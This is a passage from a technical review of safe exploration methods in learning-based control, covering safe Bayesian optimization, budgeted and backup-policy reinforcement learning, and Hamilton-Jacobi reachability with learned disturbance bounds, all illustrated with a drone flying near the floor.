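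LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next. A poor kernel or a poor β can now waste tests, but it cannot make the algorithm choose an unsafe setting, so engineers can adjust β freely during the search. LoSBO did better than SafeOpt in the table even when SafeOpt had the correct norm, probably because LoSBO could use the optimistic β = 2, which would have been dangerous in SafeOpt. However, there is no theorem about how much LoSBO will explore, and the team suspects that it would get stuck on some functions, though they met none in their experiments.

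LoSBO can still fail at the dip at 0.5 if L is set too low. Suppose E is 1 cm and the engineers set L to 150 cm per unit. The reading of zero at 0.4 then gives a worst case of 0 − 1 − 150 × 0.1 = −16 cm at 0.5, so LoSBO approves the setting and the drone hits the floor. With the true limit of 200 cm per unit, the worst case is −21 cm and LoSBO rejects the setting.

The noise limit E matters in the same way. If a sensor assumed to be accurate to 1 cm once reads 5 cm too high, LoSBO can certify settings whose true values are up to 4 cm below the threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, as is usually assumed, no finite E covers every possible error, although errors far beyond a generous limit would be very rare.

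In the experiments, the team computed L from the true function and added 10%. The clean record in the table therefore shows how LoSBO performs with a correct slope limit, but not how an engineer would find one. Fiedler and colleagues suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating L from tests would be circular, because those tests would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also calls finding an upper bound on L "not trivial" in practice. The advantage of LoSBO is that someone who knows the machine can dispute a proposed L, such as "Clearance never changes by more than 2 cm when the setting changes by 0.01."

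### Estimating the norm during exploration

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, kept the norm but tried to estimate it as the data came in. A neural network first predicts the norm from the current estimate and from how densely the tests cover the range. To guard against a prediction that is too low, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, each a sum of kernel bumps with random positions and weights. It then checks that B is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for the limited number drawn.

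The bound tightens with more data. In one example with a true norm of 1, the algorithm required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. In another, with a true norm of 2, PACSBO and SafeOpt were both deliberately given assumptions that were too optimistic. SafeOpt tested unsafe settings, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe.

The theorem guarantees with a chosen probability that B is large enough, provided that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. This condition is the untested assumption. In the controller example, every random function would pass through zero at the six tested settings, and the depth of its dips between them would depend on the number and size of the bumps the designers allowed. The paper acknowledges that one can construct functions that violate the assumption, especially when the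 true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the designers allow only small weights.

Their 2025 follow-up replaces the average with a ranking. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains. A formula limits how many it may discard, to just under 80 with the team's settings. Tokmak and colleagues also proved that the whole search is safe with a chosen probability, which the earlier paper had not done. With their settings, that probability is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is modest for a machine that must not fail. This bound itself holds with 99% confidence.

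In tests, the algorithm stayed safe on six simulated control tasks. One was landing a lunar lander in wind, where SafeOpt sometimes crashed the lander when its norm bound was small. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without running an unsafe experiment. In a separate check on 200 artificial functions, it underestimated the norm twice.

However, those 200 functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the ones the algorithm generates to set its bound. The check therefore barely tests the main assumption, that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same source as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to "nature's probability space", and that their method in effect imposes a prior belief on the unknown function. They reply that SafeOpt's fixed bound is also a prior belief,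 one that data cannot correct. That seems a fair comparison with SafeOpt, but it doesn't help an engineer whose machine has a narrow dip of a kind the random functions hardly ever contain.

A later paper from the same group, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), drops both the norm and the slope limit. Its method generates random functions that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as the error bars. Designers can include functions with sudden jumps, which a slope limit would rule out. They must still assume that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones, so the error bars can miss a jump that nobody thought to include.

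Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the true norm by extrapolation. As measurements become denser, the norm of the smoothest function through them rises towards the true norm. For many common kernels, the rate at which it levels off depends on how smooth the true function is, so one can fit a curve to the rise and estimate its limit. The method requires exact measurements across the whole range and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel alone demands. It suits a function that a computer can evaluate at will, such as a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation, but it cannot be used for a region that is too dangerous to sample. Even in a safe region, the initial measurements must be dense enough. In the controller example, the norm of the smoothest function would stay at zero until a test landed inside the dip.

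### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Another option is to allow some unsafe tests. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that lets the user choose what share α of tests may be unsafe. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust error bars according to how often earlier ones were wrong, and needs no assumption about the smoothness of the safety function.

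The algorithm keeps a running tally that rises with each unsafe test and falls with each safe one. As the tally rises, the error bars widen. Once the tally reaches 1, the error bars become infinite, and the algorithm may test only the settings that the user knew to be safe at the start. Testing those settings lowers the tally again.

For example, suppose the user plans 50 tests, allows 30% of them to be unsafe and starts the tally at zero. With the step size from the paper's experiments, an unsafe test adds about 1.45 and a safe one subtracts about 0.55. A single early unsafe test therefore sends the algorithm back to its starting settings for one test, after which the tally is about 0.90 and exploration can resume. Because the tally never rises far above 1, no more than 15 tests can be unsafe, whatever the function looks like.

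In simulations with a deliberately wrong kernel, more than 30% of SafeOpt's tests were unsafe for a considerable part of the run, although it is designed to avoid unsafe tests entirely. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% limit on unsafe tests throughout, and its setting reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

The narrow dip does not invalidate this guarantee, because hitting the floor at 0.5 counts as one of the 15 permitted violations. The guarantee now assumes that the starting settings are safe and that each test reveals whether it was safe. If the safety readings are noisy, the user also needs a limit on how often large errors occur, so that the algorithm can treat borderline readings as violations.

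The method also works only if the user can tolerate more than one unsafe test over the whole run, because otherwise safe tests would no longer lower the tally. This is acceptable for a film recommendation service, one of the applications Zhang and colleagues tried, where an unsafe test is a film the viewer dislikes. The method is unsuitable for a drone that would be destroyed by its first crash.

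## Learning the dynamics while keeping a way back

SafeMDP started with a model of where each move would take the rover and had to learn which squares were dangerous. A drone near the floor presents roughly the opposite problem. Its designers know that touching the floor counts as failure, but they do not know exactly where a given thrust will take the drone, because nobody has measured how the air affects it below 1 m. A test flight there may therefore end up lower than planned.

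In most methods for this problem, the system keeps a set of dynamics models that fit its data. It accepts a plan only if, under every model in the set, the plan avoids unsafe states and ends in a region where the system can certainly stay safe. It then carries out the most informative of the accepted plans and discards the models that don't fit the new data.

Suppose, as before, that the drone has measured a downward push of 0.5 m/s² at 1 m, and that the push changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre. At a depth of d metres below the 1 m line, the push lies between 0.5 − 2d and 0.5 + 2d. The engineers consider a dip in which the drone crosses the line at speed v, brakes at full thrust (5 m/s² in still air) and climbs back. In the worst case it turns round at the depth where v²/2 = 4.5d − d², and in the best case where v²/2 = 4.5d + d². If it crosses the line at 2.5 m/s, its lowest point is between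 14 and 39 cm above the floor. It gets back above 1 m under every model in the set, so the engineers accept the plan. At 3 m/s it turns round 16 cm above the floor in the best case but hits the floor in the worst case, so they reject the plan.

### When a test misses its target

The engineers cannot choose the exact height of the next measurement because they cannot predict where the drone will turn round. A dip meant to take a reading at 20 cm may not go that low. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* shows that such a test is useful anyway. Under some models in the set, the dip at 2.5 m/s does reach 20 cm. If the drone gets there, it takes the reading. If it turns round at 35 cm instead, that rules out the models with the strongest push.

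A small miss could also be due to noise, so the paper uses three tolerances to make this argument precise:

- ε_c is the width of the model's error band above which a measurement counts as informative.
- ε_d is the width that a plan must promise to encounter, under at least one plausible model.
- ε is the margin that a policy must keep from every limit for the final guarantee to cover it.

The planning tolerance ε_d has to be larger than ε_c because the real path may drift away from the planned one. For a plan of H steps, the paper sets

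ε_d = ε_c + L_w · S · (ε_c + η), where S = Σ (L + L_w)^k for k from 0 to H − 1.

Here L bounds how much the dynamics can magnify a small difference in one step, L_w bounds how quickly the width of the error band changes from place to place, and η is the largest possible noise. With L = 1, L_w = 0.2, ε_c = 0.01 and η = 0.001, ε_d is about 0.07 for a plan of 10 steps and 0.42 for a plan of 20. Longer plans therefore leave much more uncertainty unexplored unless ε_c is far smaller, which takes many more measurements.

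Exploration stops when no accepted plan, under any plausible model, leads to a place where the error band is at least ε_d wide. The system can then certify any policy that would keep the real system at least ε inside its limits for H steps and bring it back to the safe set, provided engineers could reach that policy by gradually changing one they had already accepted, using only safe policies on the way. It may first need a few extra steps to reach the right starting point. The model may still be badly wrong about places that no such policy visits. The lower limit on ε grows in proportion to the noise.

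Learning this much is wasteful if the drone only has to hover at 1 m. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward the best accepted plan is guaranteed to earn. It stops once the difference is small enough, even if large areas remain unexplored. It also saves time by replanning as soon as it has an informative measurement. Although it always has a safe route back, it rarely needs to take it.

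In simulation, SageDynX steered a drone along a heart-shaped path and a car around a track. The team measured how far each vehicle strayed from the course taken by a controller that knew the true dynamics. Over ten runs per task, SageDynX's total deviation was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. Planning each control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds. To make this possible, the program checked plans against a finite sample of models instead of the whole set.

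The guarantee depends on a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, and Fiedler's team found that engineers cannot reliably supply this kind of bound. It also requires a starting region in which the system can stay indefinitely and move between any two states. A hovering drone probably has such a region, but an aeroplane that must keep moving would need a different one, such as a holding pattern.

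### Safety as a budget

In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a robot learns in episodes and returns to a starting state after each one. The paper uses a looser definition of safety. Each step may incur a cost, for example 1 for every collision, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a set limit. With a limit of 2, a robot that bumps into obstacles twice per episode on average counts as safe.

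Their algorithm, ActSafe, ignores the task at first. It considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. From these, it picks the one that could encounter the most uncertainty, judging each policy by the plausible model under which that uncertainty is greatest. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts optimizing for the task's reward under the same cost rule.

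As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs stays within the budget, and that it eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by gradual expansion. The proof assumes a known norm bound and at least one policy that is safe from the start. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no cost during learning. A version that planned with the average model did incur costs, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety rule, but both reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

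Gaussian processes are hard to use with camera images, so the team trained several neural networks for the image-based tasks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A network with random initial weights cannot predict danger, so every method got a 200,000-step warm-up in which safety was not directly penalised. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than earlier algorithms, including LAMBDA, which earned slightly more reward. In three harder tasks where rewards were rare, ActSafe broke the constraint once.

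As and colleagues describe the warm-up, which made up less than 5% of all the data, as a stand-in for data gathered under supervision. But a learner that is free to make mistakes for 200,000 steps may already have encountered many of the hazards it later avoids. The camera experiments are therefore good evidence that ActSafe can limit further violations, but much weaker evidence that it can predict a kind of danger it has never encountered. Using ActSafe on a drone this way would require a way to do the warm-up without crashing.

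### A cautious policy to fall back on

An algorithm that explores first and performs the task later may do the task very badly while exploring. Wendl and colleagues avoid this with SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

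Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4. (The actual rule also discounts later costs.) If the estimate for a proposed action is 5, the total is 9 and the robot may go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes control. This lets the robot visit places that the cautious policy would never enter, as long as that policy could get it out again within the budget.

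The pessimistic estimate uses the best available model but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. In theory, the penalty is large enough that the estimated cost is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model, which is too hard to find directly.

SOOPER tries out riskier behaviour only in its world model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives the reward that this policy could earn in the worst case. The learner therefore gains by avoiding a takeover only when it can safely earn more. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while it works on the task. Wendl and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total reward lost during learning. For suitably smooth dynamics, this limit grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

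The safety guarantee requires that, from every state, the cautious policy has no higher cost than the best policy that satisfies the constraint. If the drone's cautious policy is to climb at full thrust and the engineers have wrongly left Model C out of the set of plausible models, SOOPER may let the drone go below 1 m, where full thrust cannot save it.

The team tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had been trained on slightly wrong dynamics. It was the only method to stay within the cost limit in all five. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier algorithm with a backup policy, and two standard methods that do not guarantee safety during learning. The team generally estimated costs by averaging over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

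They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics-based simulator. Across five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, because the car had delays and random effects that the simulator did not fully reproduce. However, the limit applied only to average cost, and the car could start again after each attempt.

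### When the same command can end differently

Gusts can send a drone to different places even if it repeats the same commands. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) handle this in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* by learning two probabilities for every control (a complete programme of commands). The safety level is the probability that the system is inside the safe region at a given time. The reset level is the probability that it is somewhere from which the operators can restart it.

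A control is acceptable if its safety level never falls below 1 − ε during the run and its reset level at the end is at least 1 − ξ, where ε and ξ are the risks the user will tolerate. The safety condition limits the risk at each moment separately, so the risk over the whole run can be much higher. For example, if ten equally likely flights each leave the safe region briefly, and no two are outside at the same time, then at least 90% of them are inside at any moment. The control meets the safety condition with ε = 0.1 even though every flight is unsafe at some point.

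The method starts with a control that meets both conditions. It runs the control many times, estimates the two probabilities and uses a kernel to predict them for similar controls. It then picks the most uncertain control whose pessimistic estimates are still acceptable. It stops when the largest error bar among the acceptable controls is below a chosen threshold. In theory, the method needs many runs per control, because that number has to grow faster than the number of controls tested. The difference between the two growth rates shrinks as the dynamics get smoother.

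In the simulated test, a vehicle followed two directions in turn and then steered back towards its starting point, with strong random disturbances in one part of the area. After 1,000 rounds of exploration, the team compared predicted and simulated safety levels for 1,000 randomly chosen controls. When the vehicle could explore without limits, the mean squared error was 0.002, a typical error of about 5 percentage points. It rose to 0.37 with a tolerated risk of 50%, 0.52 with 30% and 0.70 with 10%, where the typical error was 84 percentage points.

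These errors do not contradict the paper's guarantee, which covers only predictions for controls that the method has certified. Most of them are probably false-danger errors. The kernel estimate of the safety level falls towards zero far from the data, so the method predicts that controls there are almost certainly unsafe. That is a reasonable default for deciding what to try next, but it would badly mislead someone who read the map of predicted safety levels as a description of how safe each control really is. As the tolerated risk shrinks, the method tests a smaller range of controls, and the default covers more of the map.

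### Where exploration settles

Better data allow a larger safe region, which in turn provides more data. Yang and colleagues ask where this process ends. They represent uncertainty as a list of possible next states for each state-action pair, and their algorithm alternates between two steps.

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current lists. This amounts to a game in which the system chooses each action and an opponent chooses the worst next state still on the list.
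2. It explores the whole zone, which leaves only the true next state on each list inside. It then shortens the lists outside by removing next states that would break the slope limit L.

Each round can only shorten the lists and enlarge the zone. When both stop changing, the system has reached what Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The zone is then as large as the model permits, and more data from it would not make the model more precise.

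Finding every next state that the slope limit excludes is NP-hard, so the team used a quicker check. It removes a next state if it is too far from every possible outcome of some other state and action. This can leave impossible outcomes on the lists, but it never removes the true outcome if L is large enough.

They tested the algorithm on a simple simulated system with a position, a velocity and five possible accelerations, all whole numbers. The algorithm began with an exact model of a small area around standstill and a rough one elsewhere. The smallest valid L was 1.73.

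| Assumed slope limit L | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16% was enough to stop exploration almost immediately. The grid is probably part of the reason. No two whole-number points are between 1.42 and 2 apart, so raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 suddenly allows neighbouring state-action pairs to lead to next states 2 apart. The drop might be more gradual in a continuous system. The initial knowledge mattered just as much. Halving the radius of the area with exact knowledge from 2 to 1 reduced the share found from 100% to 0.44%.

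Yang and colleagues advise engineers to start with a high L and lower it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. In this example, exploration increased sharply only when L was within about 10% of the true value, which leaves little room for error. An engineer who did not know the true value would see the zone grow as L fell, but would have no clear sign of when to stop.

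Even when the algorithm found the whole safe zone, each state-action pair outside it still had 5.6 false possibilities on average. These did no harm because all of those pairs really were unsafe. In a pendulum task, however, the algorithm stopped exploring after finding only about 52% of the truly safe zone, so the system would go on avoiding the rest. That remainder may have been impossible to certify from safe data, or the quicker check may have left too many false possibilities on the lists.

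### Learning from a similar transition

To get past such an equilibrium, the system needs new information about how the outside resembles the inside. An older method lets the designer supply it directly. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) starts from the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a low wire before crossing between two towers. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, looks for safe actions that resemble the ones it would need to reach its goal, and tries those first.

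An analogy consists of a rule that matches the outcomes of two actions and a number Δ that limits the total difference between the probabilities of matched outcomes. In a platform game, landing two squares ahead after a jump from square 10 might match landing two squares ahead after a jump from square 40. If practice at square 10 has given estimates of the probabilities there that are accurate to within 0.02 in total, and Δ is also 0.02, the estimates for square 40 are accurate to within 0.04 in total.

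The explorer must also identify every place an action could take it, and no finite number of jumps can show that a very rare outcome is impossible. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, a known value. Suppose τ is 0.1, and the character never fell short at square 10, so the probability of falling short at square 40 is at most 0.04. Because 0.04 is below τ, the algorithm treats falling short there as impossible. It adds the jump to its safe set only if it can also establish a safe way back.

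In their platform game, two actions were analogous if they were the same action on the same type of surface (concrete, ice or sand) and the situations differed only in horizontal position. The explorer could therefore learn at one end of a platform how a jump would work at the other. It never reached an unsafe state in this game or in a grid of islands surrounded by danger. Three methods that used the analogies without a safety rule averaged between 83 and 768 unsafe states in the game and between 85 and 5,016 in the grid, so the analogies alone did not keep them safe.

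The proof assumes that Δ is correct, so an analogy misleads when the true difference is larger. Suppose one stretch of ice is covered by a film of water, and jumps from it fall short 20% of the time. If the designer treats all ice as analogous, with Δ set to 0.02, practice on dry ice will lead the algorithm to rule out falling short on wet ice. More practice on dry ice will narrow the error bar without correcting the mistake.

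The risk is greatest when the feature that makes a place dangerous also changes the dynamics there. A person can learn balance on a low wire, but not how to handle the wind between two towers. Similarly, flights at 2 m may be a good guide to the air at 1.5 m but a poor one at 20 cm, where the floor changes the flow.

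## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with learned disturbance bounds

Engineers may not know how hard the air pushes on a drone 20 cm above the floor, but they may still be able to estimate the maximum force. They can express this limit as a *disturbance bound*, a set that they assume contains the difference between the real dynamics and their model at a given state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, takes a model, a disturbance bound and an unsafe set, and finds every state from which the system can stay out of the unsafe set even if the disturbance is always the worst the bound allows.

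A reachability analysis is only as reliable as its disturbance bound. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) learned the bound from flight data and proved that it has to be correct at far fewer states than researchers had usually assumed.

### A game against the air

The method treats safe flight as a game between the controller, which chooses the thrust, and an imaginary opponent, which chooses any disturbance within the bound. The opponent's choice can depend on the current thrust but not on future thrust. The score, which the controller tries to maximize and the opponent tries to minimize, is the smallest safety margin during the flight. For the drone, the margin l(x) is the height above the floor.

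The value function V(x) is the lowest future safety margin from state x when both players play optimally. If V(x) ≥ 0, the controller can avoid failure forever, as long as the real disturbance stays within the bound. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the safe set for that bound.

The drone is simple enough to work out V by hand. Full thrust brakes a descent at 5 m/s² in still air. If D is the largest downward push in the bound, a drone at height h that is descending at speed v has

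V = h − v²/(2(5 − D)),

which is its height minus its worst-case stopping distance. If the drone is hovering or climbing, it is already at its lowest point and V = h. For the descent on which Models A and B disagreed, from 0.8 m at 2 m/s, V is 0.23 m with a bound of 1.5 m/s² and −0.2 m with a bound of 3 m/s².

Most systems have no such formula. A computer then solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality on a grid of states:

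0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d (∂V/∂x)·f(x, u, d) }, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here f is the state's rate of change under the model, u is the action, d is any disturbance in the bound D̂(x), and V(x, t) is the worst margin between time t and the end of the flight, T.

- The condition V(x, T) = l(x) means that at the end of the flight, with no future left, the worst margin is the present one. The computation starts here and works backwards in time.
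- The term l(x) − V(x, t) is never negative, because the worst margin from now on cannot be better than the margin now. It is zero when the present moment is the worst, as it is for a climbing drone.
- The product (∂V/∂x)·f(x, u, d) is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The opponent picks the d that makes this rate as low as possible, and the controller picks the u that makes the resulting rate as high as possible.
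- The term ∂V/∂t allows for the shrinking time that remains. Inside the safe set it disappears when T is far enough away, and V then depends only on the state.

The outer minimum must be zero, so in every state either the present moment is the worst one or V stays constant while both players make their best choices. The drone's formula satisfies this condition. When the drone is at 1.2 m and descending at 2 m/s, with a bound of 1.5, V is 0.63 m. After 0.1 seconds of full thrust against the worst push, the drone is at 1.02 m and descending at 1.65 m/s. V is still 0.63 m because the stopping distance has shrunk by as much as the height.

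The solution also provides a safe policy, which always takes the u that solves the max-min problem. For the drone near the floor, this is full thrust. Fisac and colleagues use the safe policy in a *safety filter*, a supervisor that lets any controller act until the model predicts that safety is at risk, then overrides it. Their filter lets the learning algorithm choose any control while V(x) > 0 and applies the safe policy otherwise.

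The disturbance bound determines the height at which the filter takes over. For a drone descending at 2 m/s, that height is 0.57 m if the bound is 1.5 m/s² and 1.0 m if it is 3 m/s². A large bound keeps the learner away from much of the room, but if the bound is too small, the filter takes over too late. With a bound of 1.5 m/s² and an actual downward push of 3 m/s², the drone starts braking at 0.57 m and hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s.

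### Turning flight data into a bound

Fisac and colleagues learn the bound from the model's errors. Their model predicts a small drone's vertical acceleration from gravity and the thrust command, plus an unknown term d(x) for everything else. During flight, the program estimates the real acceleration and subtracts the part predicted from gravity and thrust. The remainder is a measurement of d at that height and speed.

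A Gaussian process fitted to these measurements gives an estimate d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state. The bound is

D̂(x) = [d̄(x) − zσ(x), d̄(x) + zσ(x)],

where z is 1.96 if the true disturbance should lie inside with a probability of 95%. The program computes this interval at every point of the grid and then solves the inequality. In well-explored air the interval is narrow, so the drone gains room.

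Far from the data, the interval returns to the prior, the Gaussian process's starting assumptions. In these experiments, the prior estimate was zero and the program fitted the prior standard deviation to the flight data. Calm flights therefore produce a narrow bound everywhere, even in air that nobody has measured.

Suppose the logs from above 1 m give a prior standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Near the floor, the bound is then about ±0.98 m/s², which is tighter than the 1.5 m/s² the engineers chose before they had any data. A drone descending at 1.5 m/s may now wait to brake until it is 0.28 m above the floor. If Model B is true and the pull below 1 m is 3 m/s², the drone needs 0.56 m to stop, so it crashes. The width of the bound near the floor is a guess based on the air higher up, and, as with SafeOpt's norm bound, the logs cannot show whether it is right.

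### One level set is enough

The usual way to guarantee safety with such a filter was to assume that the bound held everywhere, or at least everywhere outside the unsafe set. Corollary 2 in the paper requires the bound to hold only on one *level set* of V, the set of all states where V has the same value α, with α at least zero. If the true disturbance lies within the bound at every state in that set, the safe policy can keep the system among the states with V ≥ α forever.

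The proof relies on a physical system moving continuously. To get from a state with V above α to one with V below α, the system has to pass through the level set. The bound is correct there, so the safe policy can stop V from falling further.

With a bound of 1.5 m/s² for the drone, the level set V = 1.1 m includes hovering at 1.1 m and descending at 1 m/s at a height of 1.24 m or at 2 m/s at 1.67 m. Every state on it is above 1 m, where Models A, B and C agree and all respect the bound. If the safe policy takes over whenever V falls to 1.1 m, the drone will never go below 1.1 m, whichever model is true. Under Model C the bound is badly wrong near the floor, but this does not matter because the drone never gets there.

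This avoids the dilemma of testing predictions about danger. The engineers only need to know what the air does along a surface that surrounds the danger, not what it does at 20 cm, and they can choose a surface in air that the drone has already explored. The drawback is that the drone can neither use the space between the surface and the danger nor learn about it.

The condition is also stricter than safety requires, because a disturbance outside the bound does no harm if it pushes the drone away from the floor.

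Engineers still have to know the unsafe set. The margin l(x) measures the distance to a floor whose position somebody has entered. If a thin wire crosses the room and nobody has entered its position, V will be high right next to the wire, and no amount of data on the air will correct this. The result also doesn't establish which level set has a correct bound, or whether any does. A level set contains infinitely many states, but the drone's logs contain finitely many measurements, so to cover the gaps between measurements, the engineers again need an assumption about how quickly the disturbance can change.

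### Checking the bound in flight

Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, and in the meantime new measurements may contradict the old bound. Fisac and colleagues therefore also let the safety filter override the learner when the latest data make the bound look unreliable, even if V is still well above zero.

Their global test applies Corollary 2 directly. It evaluates the probability, given all the data so far, that the bound holds everywhere on at least one level set between V = 0 and the drone's current V. If this probability falls to a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over. In principle, this puts a lower limit on the probability that the drone will stay safe permanently.

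In practice the test is hard to compute. The chance that the bound holds at every state can be much lower than the chance that it holds at any one of them. If the bound had a 95% chance of holding at each of 25 states and the errors were independent, the chance that it held at all 25 would be only 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but finding it requires a calculation that the numerical methods of the time could do efficiently for only about 25 points. Fisac and colleagues suggest checking about 25 points on each level set separately and taking the level set with the best result. The computed probability can still be too high, because the calculation does not check the bound at the remaining states.

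The local test computes only the probability that the bound holds at the drone's current state. This probability starts at 95%. If the uncertainty stays the same, it drops to about 83% when new data move the estimate by one standard deviation, and to about 50% when they move it to the edge of the bound. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over until the drone reaches a state where the test passes again. The test gives only a weak formal guarantee that, with at least the computed probability, V will not fall at this moment.

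Even so, the local test can save the drone in the earlier example, where the learned bound near the floor was ±0.98 m/s² and Model B was true. The drone crosses the 1 m line at 1.5 m/s and begins to measure a downward pull of 3 m/s². If the estimate takes another 10 cm to shift, the safe policy starts braking at 0.9 m and the drone stops about 34 cm above the floor. Under Model C, the test would detect the problem just as quickly, but full thrust could no longer stop the descent.

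### Three flights near the floor

Fisac and colleagues tried the framework on real quadrotor drones in a room with motion-capture cameras. The drones had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while a reinforcement learning algorithm learned to control their vertical flight. All three experiments used the simple model of height and vertical speed, and those that tested the bound in flight used only the local test.

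In one experiment, the learner began in mid-air with all its settings at zero, so its first action was to let the quadrotor fall. The disturbance bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. When the falling quadrotor reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and the quadrotor came to a hover a small distance above the ground. For a while, control switched rapidly between the learner and the filter. The constant overrides slowed the learning, because the algorithm could learn only from the effects of its own commands. After about 40 seconds it managed to climb, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following its target height, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. By then the filter intervened only during the fast descents, and the quadrotor did not crash at any point in the experiment.

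A second experiment started with the same bound and then let the program learn a new one. After 10 seconds of flight, the program fitted a Gaussian process and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set, which was too large because the fit used too little data. Soon afterwards, the quadrotor repeatedly measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound. The local test triggered the safe policy several times, which kept the quadrotor away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second, and the local test caused no further overrides. The team later compared the whole flight with this final safe set and found that the quadrotor had never left it.

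This result is important for learning disturbance bounds from data. The program made a false-safe error about the air near the floor, but the readings began to look wrong while the quadrotor still had room to climb, which revealed the error without a crash.

For the last experiment, the team used a lighter quadrotor, which was more sensitive to wind, and a bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards. Its effect was stronger at lower heights. With the local test, the quadrotor quickly detected the mismatch and avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight. Without the test, it kept using the old bound and struck the ground repeatedly.

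The comparison shows that the safe policy alone was not enough once the bound was wrong. It is less clear how often the local test would succeed, because the paper shows one flight with it and one without. The fan was also a fairly easy case because its effect increased gradually on the way down. A disturbance that started suddenly at 20 cm would have given much less warning.

### Errors that depend on the command

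Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance depends on the drone's state but not on its commands. A worn propeller violates this assumption. If it produces 10% less thrust than the model predicts, the error is small at low thrust and largest at full thrust, when the safe policy depends on the rotors most.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, write the model's error as d₁(x) + d₂(x)u, so that part of it can grow with the command u. They train five neural networks on the same data, use the average as the model, and set the error bounds at three standard deviations of the networks' predictions.

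In a simulated pendulum task with 300 training samples, the resulting safe set lay entirely inside the true one, while a safe set computed from the average model alone included some unsafe states. The team also tried conformal prediction, the calibration method behind SAFE-BOCP, to get one bound for all states. The largest errors anywhere determined the bound's width, which left the safe set empty.

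They then tested a small wheeled robot that carried a load and had to stay within a rectangular area. They started it from two states that were safe according to the average model, and it left the area both times. It stayed inside when they started it from two nearby states that were safe according to the bounds. Four runs are too few to establish how reliable the bounds are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between the networks may not reflect the real errors, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

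### The data-driven Hamiltonian

All these methods begin with a model and then bound its error. The dynamics, however, enter the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality in only one place, the term for how fast the controller can raise V. Without a separate disturbance, this term is the *Hamiltonian*,

H(x, p) = max_u p·f(x, u),

where p is the slope ∂V/∂x. Anyone who has a lower limit on H can compute a safe set without a model of f.

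Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, get this limit from flight logs and a Lipschitz constant L. Each log entry i records a state xⁱ, an action and the resulting rate of change vⁱ. At a new state x, the same action must give a rate of change within L·|x − xⁱ| of vⁱ. The program takes the worst case for each entry and then uses the entry with the best worst case:

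Ĥ(x, p) = max_i ( p·vⁱ − L·|x − xⁱ|·|p| ).

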